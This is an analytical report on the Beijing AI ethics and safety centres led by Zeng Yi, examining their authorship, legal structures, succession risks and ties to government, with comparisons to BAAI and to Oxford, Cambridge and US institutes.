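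Huang, who had become BAAI's chairman by November 2024, has written about the risks of advanced AI for years. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (2024), Elmgren and Guest mention a 2021 paper he co-authored on technical countermeasures to the risks of artificial general intelligence, and report his prediction that physical control will be "impossible" once AI surpasses people in cognition and perception. With a chairman who holds such views, BAAI is less likely to abandon its safety work if one center director leaves.

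The other is Yang Yaodong of Peking University. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a biography for a 2024–2025 fellowship, lists him as BAAI's Chief Scientist for LLM (large language model) Safety. He researches alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values, and has led alignment work on several Chinese models, including Baichuan2.

Yang's post is more technical than Zeng's was. Zeng's BAAI center is known for principles that other institutions could endorse, whereas Yang studies how models are trained and how they behave. That focus probably suits a developer of large models better. So Yang hasn't simply taken over Zeng's old job, and no source presents him as Zeng's successor.

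BAAI has again given a senior role to a professor employed elsewhere. Yang has his own laboratory at Peking University and runs the safety center there, which the university describes as combining computer science, law and ethics. If he left BAAI, much of his research would presumably go with him. The fellowship biography is the only evidence in this report for his BAAI title, and it does not show whether he still holds it.

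### Yang's links to both sides

Yang is also the clearest personal link between BAAI and Zeng's newer organisations. According to Elmgren and Guest, a slide at Beijing-AISI's announcement ceremony listed him among the institute's "core research forces". They say Zeng had led the institute since mid-2024, so the institute predates the April 2025 biography that calls him its founding dean.

The link doesn't amount to a partnership between the two institutions. The Liu Chao Lab lists Peking University, but not BAAI, among the institutions whose teams Beijing-AISI invited to work with it. Yang didn't list BAAI as an affiliation on his 2025 paper with Zeng. He seems to work with Zeng as a Peking University professor, though he also has a BAAI title. He could carry ideas and contacts between BAAI and Beijing-AISI, but no joint project between them has come to light.

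CnAISDA is another point of contact, though BAAI and Zeng take part in it separately. BAAI belongs to the network, and Zeng is one of the people who helped build it. Singer and colleagues introduce him as a professor at the Institute of Automation, and their summary of his career does not mention BAAI.

### The US Entity List

This separation gained some practical importance in March 2025, when the US Department of Commerce added BAAI to its Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to provide a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department often refuses. The rules can also apply to products made outside the United States. For a developer of AI models, the most obvious problem is access to advanced chips.

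BAAI's listing under these export rules does not by itself extend to the Institute of Automation or the centers there, and a shared researcher or former director doesn't change that. The rules also generally don't cover published research, so the listing doesn't ban reading BAAI's papers or writing one with its staff.

Foreign universities may still be more cautious than the law requires, especially if they can't easily tell Beijing's AI institutions apart. A partner planning to share software or equipment with Yang would have to check which of his roles the project involved. The Ethics Center, with five foreign fellows and a British partner, is probably better off at the Institute of Automation than it would have been inside BAAI. Zeng can't have moved for this reason, since he had stopped using the BAAI title well before the listing.

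### What left with Zeng and what stayed

Much of the ethics programme Zeng ran at BAAI is now at the Ethics Center. His LCFI biography lists three projects from that period: Linking AI Principles, AI Governance Online and a think tank on AI for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The Ethics Center's own description includes close counterparts of all three. Its website also hosts the Beijing AI Principles and credits BAAI with leading their release. The Beijing AI Principles call for long-term research on superintelligence and for "Optimizing Symbiosis", both of which later became central themes of the Long-term Center.

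Newer work has gone ahead without BAAI. I-AIIG published an undated list of partners for a set of principles on AI and biodiversity, which includes the Ethics Center, I-AIIG and universities in Munich, Singapore and Hong Kong. BAAI, which led the release of the 2019 principles, isn't on the list.

BAAI therefore kept its interest in safety but, as far as outsiders can tell, lost the unit that Zeng had founded. It could maintain that interest because it had a chairman who cared about the subject, a large staff, public backing and enough prestige to attract someone like Yang. The ethics center seems to have had no deputy who could take over and no project that belonged more to BAAI than to Zeng.

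The comparison with Zeng's present centers is imperfect. He carried on the same work elsewhere after about 2021, which left little reason for anyone to continue it at BAAI. If he gave up the work altogether, his colleagues at the Institute of Automation would have more reason to keep the Ethics Center going, and most of them already work there. But the institute would have to want an ethics center as much as BAAI wanted a safety programme, and find someone senior enough to run it.

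## How much of the published work depends on the same authors?

Zeng Yi and research engineer Lu Enmeng co-wrote all seven works in a small sample of the centers' papers and reports from 2024 to 2026. Nobody else co-wrote more than four of them.

That result is less striking than it looks, because some of the sample came from searches for Zeng's name and the head of a laboratory normally signs most of its papers.

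### Choosing the sample

The sample consists of seven papers and reports on AI ethics, governance or alignment that name at least one of the four Beijing bodies as a publisher or an author's affiliation. Only four of the seven name the Ethics Center or the Long-term Center.

Four of the seven works appear in *Enmeng Lu*, a database record of Lu's publications. Two are editions of the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index), which scores countries on how well they govern AI. The other two are C-VARC, a collection of Chinese value rules for training and testing language models, and a paper on superalignment. The remaining three works, ForesightSafety Bench and two reports by the World Internet Conference, came from searches for Zeng's name.

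The database lists the superalignment paper as "Redefining Superalignment". This is almost certainly an earlier version of *Super Co-alignment*, which Zeng and colleagues wrote with partners from other institutions. Both date from April 2025, and both titles end with "Sustainable Symbiotic Society".

| Work | Date | Beijing bodies named | Authors | Zeng's place | Lu's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
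| AGILE Index 2024 | February 2024 | Ethics Center, Long-term Center | 17 | First | 2nd |
| Super Co-alignment | April 2025 | Long-term Center, Beijing-AISI, Key Laboratory | 16 | First | 4th |
| C-VARC | June 2025, later revised | Beijing-AISI, Key Laboratory | 9 | Last | 7th |
| AGILE Index 2025 | July 2025 | All four | 13 | First | 2nd |
| World Internet Conference report | Late 2025 | Beijing-AISI, Key Laboratory | 14 | First | 2nd |
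| ForesightSafety Bench | February 2026 | Long-term Center, Beijing-AISI, Key Laboratory | 21 | Last | 12th |
| World Internet Conference report | November 2026 | Beijing-AISI | 11 | First | 2nd |

For the two conference reports, the table counts only the writing groups and leaves out the many outside experts who commented or supplied material.

The sample leaves out two other candidates. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) applies the AGILE framework to countries' readiness for AI safety risks, but its authors are unconfirmed. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) mentions Beijing-AISI only in Zeng's biography, and most of its contributors work elsewhere, such as at Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. Four papers from 2024 and 2025 in Lu's record might also qualify, judging by their titles, so the sample is incomplete.

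A search for "Yi Zeng" also brings up a different researcher in the United States who publishes on language model safety. Each work in the sample lists at least one of the founder's Beijing affiliations, so none should be by the other researcher.

### The two measures

The first measure is the founder's share, *F*:

*F* = (works with Zeng as an author) ÷ (all works) = 7 ÷ 7 = 100 percent.

The second is the remaining share, *R*, or what would be left after removing every work by a chosen group of people:

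*R* = (works with no author from that group) ÷ (all works).

With Zeng alone in the group, *R* is 0 ÷ 7, or 0 percent. The next step is to add his two most frequent co-authors. Lu is clearly one of them, and at least eight people, with three or more works each, could be the other. The choice between them doesn't matter, because *R* is already zero.

*R* is more informative when applied to one person at a time. Removing Lu's papers also leaves none of the seven works, but removing those of any one of Huangfu Cunqing, Fan Jinyu or Zhao Feifei leaves four, or 57 percent. The published work therefore depends much more on Zeng and Lu than on the rest of the group.

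In these figures, a paper counts as lost if any one of its authors leaves, which is usually too pessimistic. The opposite extreme is to divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Zeng would then get 1/17 of the 2024 AGILE Index, 1/16 of the superalignment paper and so on, for a total of 0.52 of a paper out of seven, or about 7 percent. That is surely too low for the person who runs the laboratory.

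The author order suggests something in between. Zeng is first author on five works and last author on two, C-VARC and ForesightSafety Bench. In much of science, the first author did most of the work and the last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. If his colleagues could have finished those two papers under another supervisor, two of the seven works, or 29 percent, would remain without him. Both papers are technical projects, so the governance reports probably depend on him more than the technical work does.

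### How much did the searches decide?

A search for Zeng's name finds only works that name him, so his presence on those three papers and reports is not evidence that the work depends on him. His presence on the four works in Lu's record is more meaningful. Lu's presence on those four is likewise automatic, but Lu also appears on all three works found through Zeng.

The Ethics Center's own publication page, *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, is a better check because it covers the center's work rather than either person's. It lists principles, papers and reports that the center's scientists wrote or helped to write. Zeng appears in all 22 entries, Lu in ten and Sun Kang in eight.

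The page has no entry later than 2022 and lists one declaration twice. Five entries are documents from national or United Nations bodies, included because Zeng sat on the relevant committee or expert group. But if other scientists at the center had produced ethics work without him by 2022, it would probably be listed there.

### Who writes the AGILE Index?

The AGILE Index is the closest thing the centers have to a regular publication. Zeng, Lu and colleagues wrote both editions (2024, 2025). *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* covered 14 countries with 39 indicators, and *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* covered 40 countries with 43 indicators. Zeng is chief scientist of both, and the Long-term Center holds the copyright.

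The 2024 edition of the index shows who did what more clearly than most papers do. A core team of five, headed by Lu, worked under Zeng, and another 11 people provided data and content support. Six of the 17 authors came from the Institute of Philosophy, another part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At first sight, this makes the index less dependent on Zeng's own institute.

But the 2025 edition lists nobody from the Institute of Philosophy. Four of those six people are still authors, now listed under the Key Laboratory, Beijing-AISI or the Long-term Center, so some of this is probably relabelling rather than hiring. Three people listed under Beijing-AISI or the Key Laboratory in the 2025 edition are listed under the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in the conference's 2026 report, which suggests they were graduate students.

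The two editions also add three names to the ten already linked to the Long-term Center. One of them, Guan Xin, is listed under that center alone in both editions. This is a small sign that the center may have had someone of its own, but it doesn't show whether the center paid Guan.

Ten of the 13 authors in 2025 had also worked on the first edition, so the team has people who know how to produce the index, and not all the work passes through Zeng. The preprint record shows that Huangfu submitted the 2025 edition and that its text overlaps with the first. Such overlap is normal for an annual index, but it means the two editions are hardly independent evidence.

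The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) seems closely related to the AGILE Index. It uses 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Of the nine people in its writing group who don't work for the conference, six also co-wrote the 2025 AGILE Index. They seem to have brought the index team's expertise in comparing countries to the conference's report.

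### The alignment papers have a different senior team

Only Zeng and Lu are on all seven works. The three alignment and safety papers involve many of the same organizations as the four governance works, but a rather different set of senior colleagues. Zhao Feifei is on all three of the technical papers but none of the governance works, while Huangfu is on three of the governance works but none of the technical papers.

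The superalignment paper mainly presents ideas, and Zeng is its first and corresponding author, the one who answers for it after publication. He and his coauthors argue that outside supervision will not be enough for systems much more capable than people. They also want AI to have self-awareness and empathy, so that it would choose to act well. This is close to Zeng's long-standing hope that brain-like AI could acquire a moral sense, and it is hard to imagine the paper in this form without him.

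*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks more like ordinary laboratory research. It collects 257,609 short rules about behaviour and organises them under China's official "core socialist values". Forty annotators reviewed 36,000 of the rules, with two people checking each one and a third settling disagreements. The paper marks four authors as equal contributors, and neither Zeng nor Lu is among them.

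C-VARC and ForesightSafety Bench both list Zhao Feifei and Zeng as corresponding authors. ForesightSafety Bench (Tong et al.) also lists Zhao Feifei as one of two equal first authors. These positions are better evidence of responsibility for the research than a place in the middle of a long author list. Wang Yuwei and Zhao Dongcheng are among C-VARC's four equal contributors. The technical work therefore involves several experienced people besides Zeng, although his name is on all of it.

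### Lu Enmeng's publication record

The database lists 21 publications by Lu from 2019 to 2025, including 11 from the last two years. The number of separate research works is slightly lower because one entry is an interview and one study is listed as both a preprint and a journal article.

The earliest papers are *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* and one on the responsible use of facial recognition. Later papers cover the laboratory's brain-inspired research, including models of empathy and a robot version of the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own. In 2025, Lu published on governance, value alignment and methods for generating robot actions.

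This range makes Lu the main link between the governance and technical teams other than Zeng. But Lu isn't listed first on any of the seven works in the sample or the 22 entries on the Ethics Center's page. Lu is always second on the governance reports, which suggests a major role in writing or coordinating them. Seventh place out of nine or twelfth out of 21 could mean anything from building software to giving advice. The database record doesn't list co-authors, so it doesn't show whether Lu has published research without Zeng.

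### How often does someone from outside lead?

Zeng is the lead author on five of the seven works in the sample, and authors from his laboratory lead the other two. He is the only lead author from outside the Institute of Automation and its university. The superalignment paper has five outside authors, but none of them is its lead author.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-leads the programme behind both conference reports, though he is not in either writing group. If co-leading the programme counts as co-leading the reports, outsiders shared the lead on two of the seven works. He is also listed first on one of the 11 papers on the Ethics Center's page, a 2020 article about cross-cultural cooperation.

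Zeng's listed affiliations complicate the count. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report lists him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. The 2026 report lists him in the same role, but under Beijing-AISI and Renmin University of China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, which is not part of the academy. Going strictly by these affiliations, the founder of the Institute of Automation's Ethics Center led the 2026 report from outside the institute.

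The revised version of C-VARC, which cites a work from 2026, also suggests this. It lists Zeng under Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory and Renmin University but not the Institute of Automation, although his contact address is still at the institute. No announcement of a move has been found. He may have changed employers or taken a second post. The change is recent, since China Daily still called him a researcher at the institute in February 2026.

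The 2026 report lists Lu under the same joint heading as Zeng, but C-VARC lists no Renmin University affiliation for Lu. Lu may be under that heading only because of Beijing-AISI.

### Would another laboratory look any different?

With only seven papers in the sample, one more without Zeng would reduce his share from 100 to 88 percent. The four possible additions in Lu's record include the symbiosis principles, which Zeng helped to draft. If all four qualified and he was absent from the other three, his share would be 8 ÷ 11, or 73 percent. Even seven papers drawn at random would leave plenty of doubt about his true share. If it were 65 percent, all seven would still include him about one time in 20.

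Ordinary laboratory practice could also produce a founder's share close to 100 percent. The apparent lack of work by anyone else under the names of Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory does need explaining, because both are supposed to bring several institutions together. But the searches were for Zeng's name, so they would have missed any such work.

A fair comparison would require counting another Chinese safety group's publications over the same years, and no such count is available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and three from the model developer Z.AI. However, a single paper can't show how much a group's published work depends on particular people, because each person's share of a one-paper count is either zero or 100 percent.

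Yang Yaodong's center at Peking University would be a more useful comparison, because its head is also a professor with his own laboratory. The count should start with papers published under the center's name and record how many do not include Yang as an author. The same count for the Key Laboratory would show whether Liu Chao's team at Beijing Normal University publishes under the laboratory's name without Zeng. A few such papers would be enough to show that the Key Laboratory has a research programme outside Zeng's group.

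## Could the centers continue without their founder?

The Key Laboratory and Beijing-AISI could probably continue without Zeng Yi, at least on paper, because under their legal forms someone else is responsible for appointing a new head. The Ethics Center could continue if the Institute of Automation wanted it to. The Long-term Center probably couldn't, since it has no known legal status, budget or host.

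Without Zeng, the centers could keep their names, offices and staff but lose the research that people valued them for. Zeng co-wrote every paper and report in the sample of their work.

As of early October 2026, no public source names a successor at any of the four centers. According to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), Zeng was still dean of Beijing-AISI and a researcher at the Institute of Automation when he lectured at a Peking University college on 5 November 2025. Since then, some publications have listed him under Renmin University instead of the institute. He may already be changing jobs, although he is still listed under Beijing-AISI.

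### The Ethics Center: a unit of a state institute

Zeng's web page lists the Ethics Center as part of the Institute of Automation. A unit of this kind normally isn't a separate legal entity, so its parent institute employs its staff, signs its contracts and holds its money.

This arrangement protects the staff better than it protects the center. The research fellows work at the institute and would presumably keep their jobs if Zeng left, but another group could absorb them and give them different work. The institute could also close the center without dissolving a legal entity. The center has no publicly known charter, governing board or separate budget, and its roster lists no deputy.

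The center's work, such as comparing sets of AI principles or surveying the public, takes salaries but very little equipment, so the institute could continue it without a large grant. Finding a senior scientist who wanted to run the center would be harder, because ethics is an unusual specialty at an institute of engineers and computer scientists.

### The Long-term Center: a website and a name

No registration, legal representative, board or budget has turned up for the Long-term Center, nor has a unified social credit code, the identification number given to registered organisations in China. The center could still be registered under a Chinese name that doesn't closely match its English one.

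Judging by its public record, the center looks more like a research programme than an employer. In 2023, TIME described a survey of the Chinese public as part of Zeng's work with the center. The center claims the copyright in the AGILE Index, but a group can print a copyright line on a report without employing anyone.

An organisation like this costs almost nothing to maintain. If other institutions pay its researchers, losing a grant would not end it, and the website will last as long as someone pays for the domain. But no one is known to have a duty to appoint another director.

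### The Key Laboratory: a title from the city

A Beijing key laboratory is one that the city has officially recognised, usually inside an existing university, institute or company. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission grants the title and can withdraw it. In March 2026 the commission circulated a revised draft of its rules, the *Measures for the Recognition and Management of Beijing Key Laboratories*. It has since issued the final version, which appears in the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Justice's *List of Regulatory Documents Filed in April 2026* (2026). The details below come from the draft, and the final version may differ. Trial rules from 2023 were in force when the Key Laboratory opened.

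Under the draft, every key laboratory needs a host that is a legal entity registered in Beijing. The host appoints the director and provides money, staff, rooms and equipment. The director works under the host's leadership but can decide research directions, projects and spending. The laboratory keeps separate accounts, and its money can be used only for the laboratory.

The Institute of Automation hosts the Key Laboratory. If Zeng left, the institute could appoint another director and notify the commission in writing. The draft doesn't require the commission to approve the choice. It also doesn't set a term limit or require a deputy, so a director can stay for many years without preparing a successor.

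Under the draft, a director should spend all of his research time at the laboratory. This could be awkward for Zeng, who leads four organisations, unless most of their research counts as the laboratory's. The city may well interpret the clause loosely, but if Zeng took a full-time post at another university, the institute would have a good reason to choose a new director.

The draft also requires an academic committee of seven to 15 experts, with no more than a third from the host. The committee meets at least once a year and advises on research aims, staffing and annual reports. It can't appoint the director or control the budget, but its members would know the laboratory's work and could help a new director continue it.

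#### Staff and partner universities

An applicant for the title needs at least 40 permanent staff, 1,000 square metres of research space in Beijing and equipment that cost at least 15 million yuan. Applicants in newer fields can get some leeway on space and equipment. Postdoctoral researchers and visiting scholars don't count as permanent staff. The Key Laboratory has more than 50 researchers, but it's unclear how many of them are permanent. If it has just over 50 permanent staff, losing a dozen who followed Zeng elsewhere would take it below 40.

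That wouldn't automatically end the laboratory. The 40-person rule is a condition for applying, and existing laboratories only have to explain major staff changes in their annual reports. A large loss of staff could still hurt the laboratory at its next evaluation, which covers management, training, research results and progress on agreed tasks.

The partner universities provide some protection. The commission's *Beijing Key Laboratory Application Form* (2026) requires joint applicants to choose one host and sign an agreement on each partner's duties before they apply. The Key Laboratory predates this form, but it may have a similar agreement. If so, Peking University and Beijing Normal University made written commitments that don't depend on their relationship with Zeng.

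The laboratory also has a deputy, Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University. But the draft's full-time clause would count against any candidate who kept a main job elsewhere, and the Institute of Automation might prefer one of its own scientists to lead a laboratory it funds.

#### How long the title would last

The commission evaluates each laboratory every three years. A laboratory that fails has a year to fix its problems and loses the title if it fails again. If the first period began when the Key Laboratory opened in March 2025, its first evaluation would be due in about 2028, and it could keep its title until about 2029 even if it failed. The commission may use a different starting date, but the title could still outlast Zeng's departure by several years.

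The laboratory would still have to file annual reports and take part in the evaluations to keep the title. The commission is trying to control the number of key laboratories by merging some and closing others, so a weak laboratory could face a merger even without a scandal or funding crisis.

The draft also requires researchers to name the Key Laboratory on any work that relied mainly on its facilities, which helps explain why so many people list it on their papers. Some of the apparent growth in its publications could therefore come from researchers following this kind of rule, although it's unclear whether the 2023 rules had the same requirement.

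### Beijing-AISI: a "new-type" institution

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) sets the national rules for new-type research and development institutions. Local governments can adapt them, so Beijing's rules may differ.

An institution in this category must have its own legal personality. It can register as:

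- a private non-profit organisation
- a public institution, the usual form for Chinese universities and state research institutes
- a company

The Liu Chao Lab describes Beijing-AISI as a new-type institution but doesn't give its registration. Even so, the description is the strongest sign that any of the four bodies is legally separate from Zeng's laboratory. A separate legal entity can keep its bank account, honour its contracts and hire a new dean after the old one leaves.

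The ministry's rules also provide a way to choose that dean. An institution with several sources of investment should normally have a board that includes funders, outside experts and its own representatives. The board selects the head, approves the budget and salaries, and can amend the articles of association, which set out how the institution works. The head is usually also the legal representative, so the institution would normally have to change its registration when it appoints a new dean.

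It is unknown whether Beijing-AISI has such a board. No list of members, articles of association or annual report has turned up. The ministry only encourages institutions to publish such information, so a board could exist with little public trace. A search by the English name may also miss some records, since the Liu Chao Lab elsewhere seems to call Beijing-AISI the "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance".

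#### Money and posts

New-type institutions can earn money from their founders' investments, research grants, government contracts and technical services. Local governments can also help with buildings, equipment and running costs, and may adjust their support after a performance review. Beijing-AISI could plausibly sell safety tests to companies or public agencies. But its budget isn't public, and the municipal bureau that supervises it need not be its main funder.

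Beijing-AISI's staffing is just as uncertain. The ministry's rules let new-type institutions recruit openly, pay market salaries, and contract people from universities and research institutes to work part-time. If most of Beijing-AISI's researchers are part-timers from Zeng's laboratory, the institute could still exist legally after his departure but have hardly anyone to do the research.

Legal independence also does not guarantee an institute's survival, because under the ministry's principle for these institutions, the organisation that sets one up can dissolve it. If the city set up Beijing-AISI mainly because of Zeng, his departure could lead the city to close the institute or merge it with another.

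### Four ways things could change

The table shows the most likely effect of each change, assuming that the other three don't happen at the same time.

| Change | Ethics Center | Long-term Center | Key Laboratory | Beijing-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng moves to another post | The institute appoints a successor or drops the name | The name probably goes with him | The institute appoints a new director and tells the city | He stays as dean, or the board or founding body replaces him |
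| The Institute of Automation reorganises | Merger or closure is easy | The name survives, but staff may get other work | The title probably survives, with new people or a narrower programme | Legal status survives, but part-time staff may leave |
| The city stops paying | Little direct effect | No known direct effect | City projects shrink, and the institute has to cover more of the cost | Could be severe, depending on the city's unknown share of the budget |
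| A deputy takes over | The institute first has to find one | No deputy is known | Liu Chao could step in for a while, but the full-time clause is an obstacle to a permanent appointment alongside a university job | No deputy is known, so the institute may need an outsider |

The bodies share so many people that a decision about one could affect the others. The Institute of Automation has no evident power to close Beijing-AISI, but could weaken it by giving Zeng's colleagues other duties. A cut in city funding for Beijing-AISI might end work that also appears under the Long-term Center's name.

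The effects of a move by Zeng could also vary widely, depending on which posts he kept and who went with him. If he took a new professorship but kept his other posts, almost nothing might change. If the founding group left with him, the Institute of Automation could keep the Ethics Center and the Key Laboratory but would have to replace much of their Beijing staff.

The Ethics Center's staff jobs and archive of principles would probably survive, but new ethics work would require another leader. ChinUK, its older partnership with Cambridge, has a British co-director who could keep working with the institute, but it would still need someone on the Chinese side.

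The AGILE Index is the Long-term Center project most likely to continue without Zeng. It has an experienced team, and Beijing-AISI could publish a third edition under its own name. The center's more speculative work on living alongside superintelligent AI is closer to Zeng's own interests and would be harder to hand over.

The Key Laboratory would probably keep its title, its university partners and some of its technical research. The psychologists at Beijing Normal University could continue their own studies, and several people at the Institute of Automation have run AI safety projects.

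Beijing-AISI is building systems for testing AI ethics and safety, and these would be easier to pass on than Zeng's ideas about machine morality. A new dean could inherit the test questions and code, and hire engineers to update them. The institute might then shift from long-term research toward running a testing service.

### When an eminent collaborator dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied a harsher kind of loss, the early and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. They tracked the publications of the scientists' coauthors and compared them with those of the coauthors of similar scientists who hadn't died.

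The researchers looked at sudden deaths because other departures are hard to interpret. A famous scientist may leave because a group is already in decline, and it would then be wrong to blame the decline on the departure. A sudden death is much less likely to be related to how well the coauthors were working.

After the scientist's death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for publication quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and didn't recover. Someone who would otherwise have published 20 papers of equal quality would lose 1 to 1.6 of them. The loss was concentrated among coauthors who worked on similar topics to the scientist, while working in the same place mattered less.

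Without Zeng, his colleagues would probably write other papers, often with other people, as coauthors do when they lose a collaborator. The large technical projects already involve several people who could lead them. So the count of the centers' papers, in which removing Zeng's work left nothing, probably overstates how much the centers depend on him.

But the study measured what happened to individual researchers, not to their laboratories or centers. A center could disappear while all its former members kept publishing. The average also includes many coauthors with established careers, who would have been in a stronger position than junior staff in the scientist's laboratory. The result therefore probably fits Liu Chao or Yang Yaodong of Peking University better than the assistant professors and engineers who work with Zeng every day.

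The study also covered life scientists rather than AI researchers like Zeng's group. And a founder who moves to another university can keep advising former colleagues, or can recruit them and leave the old center with fewer people than if the founder had died.

### Three centers abroad

A center can close while its founder still leads it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and led it until it closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

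The Ethics Center also depends on a larger institution for its legal status and posts, so Zeng's presence would offer only limited protection if the Institute of Automation lost interest. Part of the Oxford institute's work survived its closure because its Centre for the Governance of AI had become an independent non-profit in 2021. Beijing-AISI could likewise carry on part of the work of Zeng's group if it does have its own legal status and money.

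Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a more encouraging example, because it kept its name and subject through several changes of leadership. Huw Price, who later co-founded ChinUK, set it up in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was its founding executive director, Catherine Rhodes later took over the role, and the historian Matthew Connelly became director in 2023.

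Having three prominent founders probably helped, as did a university willing to keep the center going and recruit new leaders. The example only partly fits the Beijing centers, which have one founder at the top. But it shows that research on extreme risks can outlast its first advocates, even in a small field.

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Elizabeth Kelly became its founding director in early 2024 and left in February 2025. That June the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that Singer and colleagues cite as a source of uncertainty about future cooperation with China.

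The American institute survived because it was part of a government agency with its own staff and budget. But the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name and put more emphasis on innovation and national security. The city could similarly keep Beijing-AISI open under a new dean but direct it towards helping local companies, with less attention to long-term risks.

The three cases suggest that the host's attitude matters at least as much as the founder's presence. The Oxford institute's host closed it while its founder was still there, whereas the hosts of the other two kept them going after their founders or first directors had left. But three well-known cases can't show how often research centers survive a change of leader.

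### Are the newer bodies a succession plan?

A young field needs someone to argue for the subject, find the first colleagues and persuade institutions to lend their names, and it would be unfair to expect a full set of deputies from the start. On this view, Zeng's four posts are a stage in building organisations that other people will eventually run.

The order in which the bodies appeared gives this view some support. The Ethics Center and the Long-term Center came first and have little visible structure. The Key Laboratory and Beijing-AISI came later and have more formal rules, more researchers, and partners outside Zeng's institute. A group would need to make roughly these changes to outlast its founder.

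It's also normal for a founder to run a new-type institution in its early years. The city and the science ministry support the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, another non-profit in this category. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, is also its dean, according to the World Robot Conference's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. Zeng's position at Beijing-AISI is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the institute was designed around him.

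CnAISDA, the network that represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes, also owes much to well-connected individuals. Singer and colleagues see its creation as a victory for a group that had spent years warning about AI risks. But it has several leading figures, including the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, and several existing institutions take part, so it could lose one of these people more easily than Beijing-AISI could lose its dean.

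The newer bodies have added formal structures, but each has also given Zeng another leadership post. This weakens the argument that his group is becoming an institution. If the aim was to share responsibility, the group could have given one of those posts to a colleague or a partner university.

BAAI's ethics center is a discouraging precedent, since there is no sign that it remained active after Zeng stopped using his title there. But Beijing-AISI began only in 2024 and the Key Laboratory opened in 2025, so the lack of a new leader by late 2026 is little evidence of whether they could find one. The Key Laboratory's first evaluation should be more informative, especially if it shows research led by the partner universities.

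In 2017, Peking University, one of those universities, decided to recruit the directors of its key laboratories through open competition and limit them to two consecutive terms. The rule doesn't apply to a laboratory at the Institute of Automation, and Beijing's draft has no equivalent. A similar rule could make succession routine, because the institute would have to look for a new director after two terms even if Zeng wanted to stay.

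## How independent are the centers of government, of companies and of one another?

At least three of the four centers answer to a Chinese public authority, and Zeng Yi, who leads all four, also advises the national government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on AI. He has still taken public positions that China's large technology companies rejected, most clearly when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But the centers' report on that letter neither endorsed nor opposed it, and Chinese leaders now give some of the same warnings.

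### What the supervising authorities can decide

The Institute of Automation, which hosts the Ethics Center and the Key Laboratory, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. The institute decides its researchers' posts and promotions, and it could close the Ethics Center. Researchers who need its support for their next promotion have a reason not to embarrass it, although these powers don't amount to a veto over each report. The Long-term Center has no known supervisor, but most of its researchers work at the same institute.

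The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI. Its power over the institute depends on the institute's legal form, which is unknown. If Beijing-AISI is a private non-profit, national regulations from 1998 require the bureau to review its founding, any change to its registration and its closure. The bureau must also carry out the first stage of the annual inspection and make sure the institute follows the law, state policy and its own charter. If Beijing-AISI is a public institution, the bureau probably has more power, including over who runs it.

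The bureau also promotes the AI industry. It and the science commission that grants the Key Laboratory its title both helped write the city's plan for spreading AI through the economy in 2024 and 2025. The plan covers uses from robotics and health care to Party propaganda, surveillance and censorship, according to *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. If Beijing-AISI found one of these uses unsafe, it would be criticizing something its own supervisor had promoted.

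Other countries have similar arrangements. The US government put its AI safety institute in a standards agency in the Department of Commerce, whose job includes helping American industry. A bureau that deals with companies every day may also be better placed to act on a safety warning than a more distant authority.

Beijing-AISI's profile on the Liu Chao Lab website describes it as a bridge between safety research, industry self-regulation and government oversight, rather than as a watchdog. It also aims to contribute to national strategies and "amplify China's voice". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, counts such bodies in Beijing and Shanghai as creations of local government. The Key Laboratory is part of a similar city effort, a "Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance" that Beijing announced when the laboratory opened. The city government seems to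 want expert partners, who can disagree with it but usually do so in private.

### Zeng's posts on state and academy committees

Zeng's own list of appointments, on the BrainCog website, includes five posts with Chinese state bodies or the academy:

| Post | Body | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Invited expert | Science ministry's research center on next-generation AI | 2018 |
| Member | National governance committee for next-generation AI, under the science ministry | 2019 |
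| Board member | AI committee of the national committee on science and technology ethics | 2020 |
| Consultation expert | China's national commission for UNESCO | 2020 |
| Chair | Committee on the ethics of information technology and AI, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2021 |

The list is undated, but it gives end dates for several past appointments and not for these five, so Zeng presumably still held them when he last updated it. Responsible AI UK's more recent biography still includes his seats on the national governance and ethics committees.

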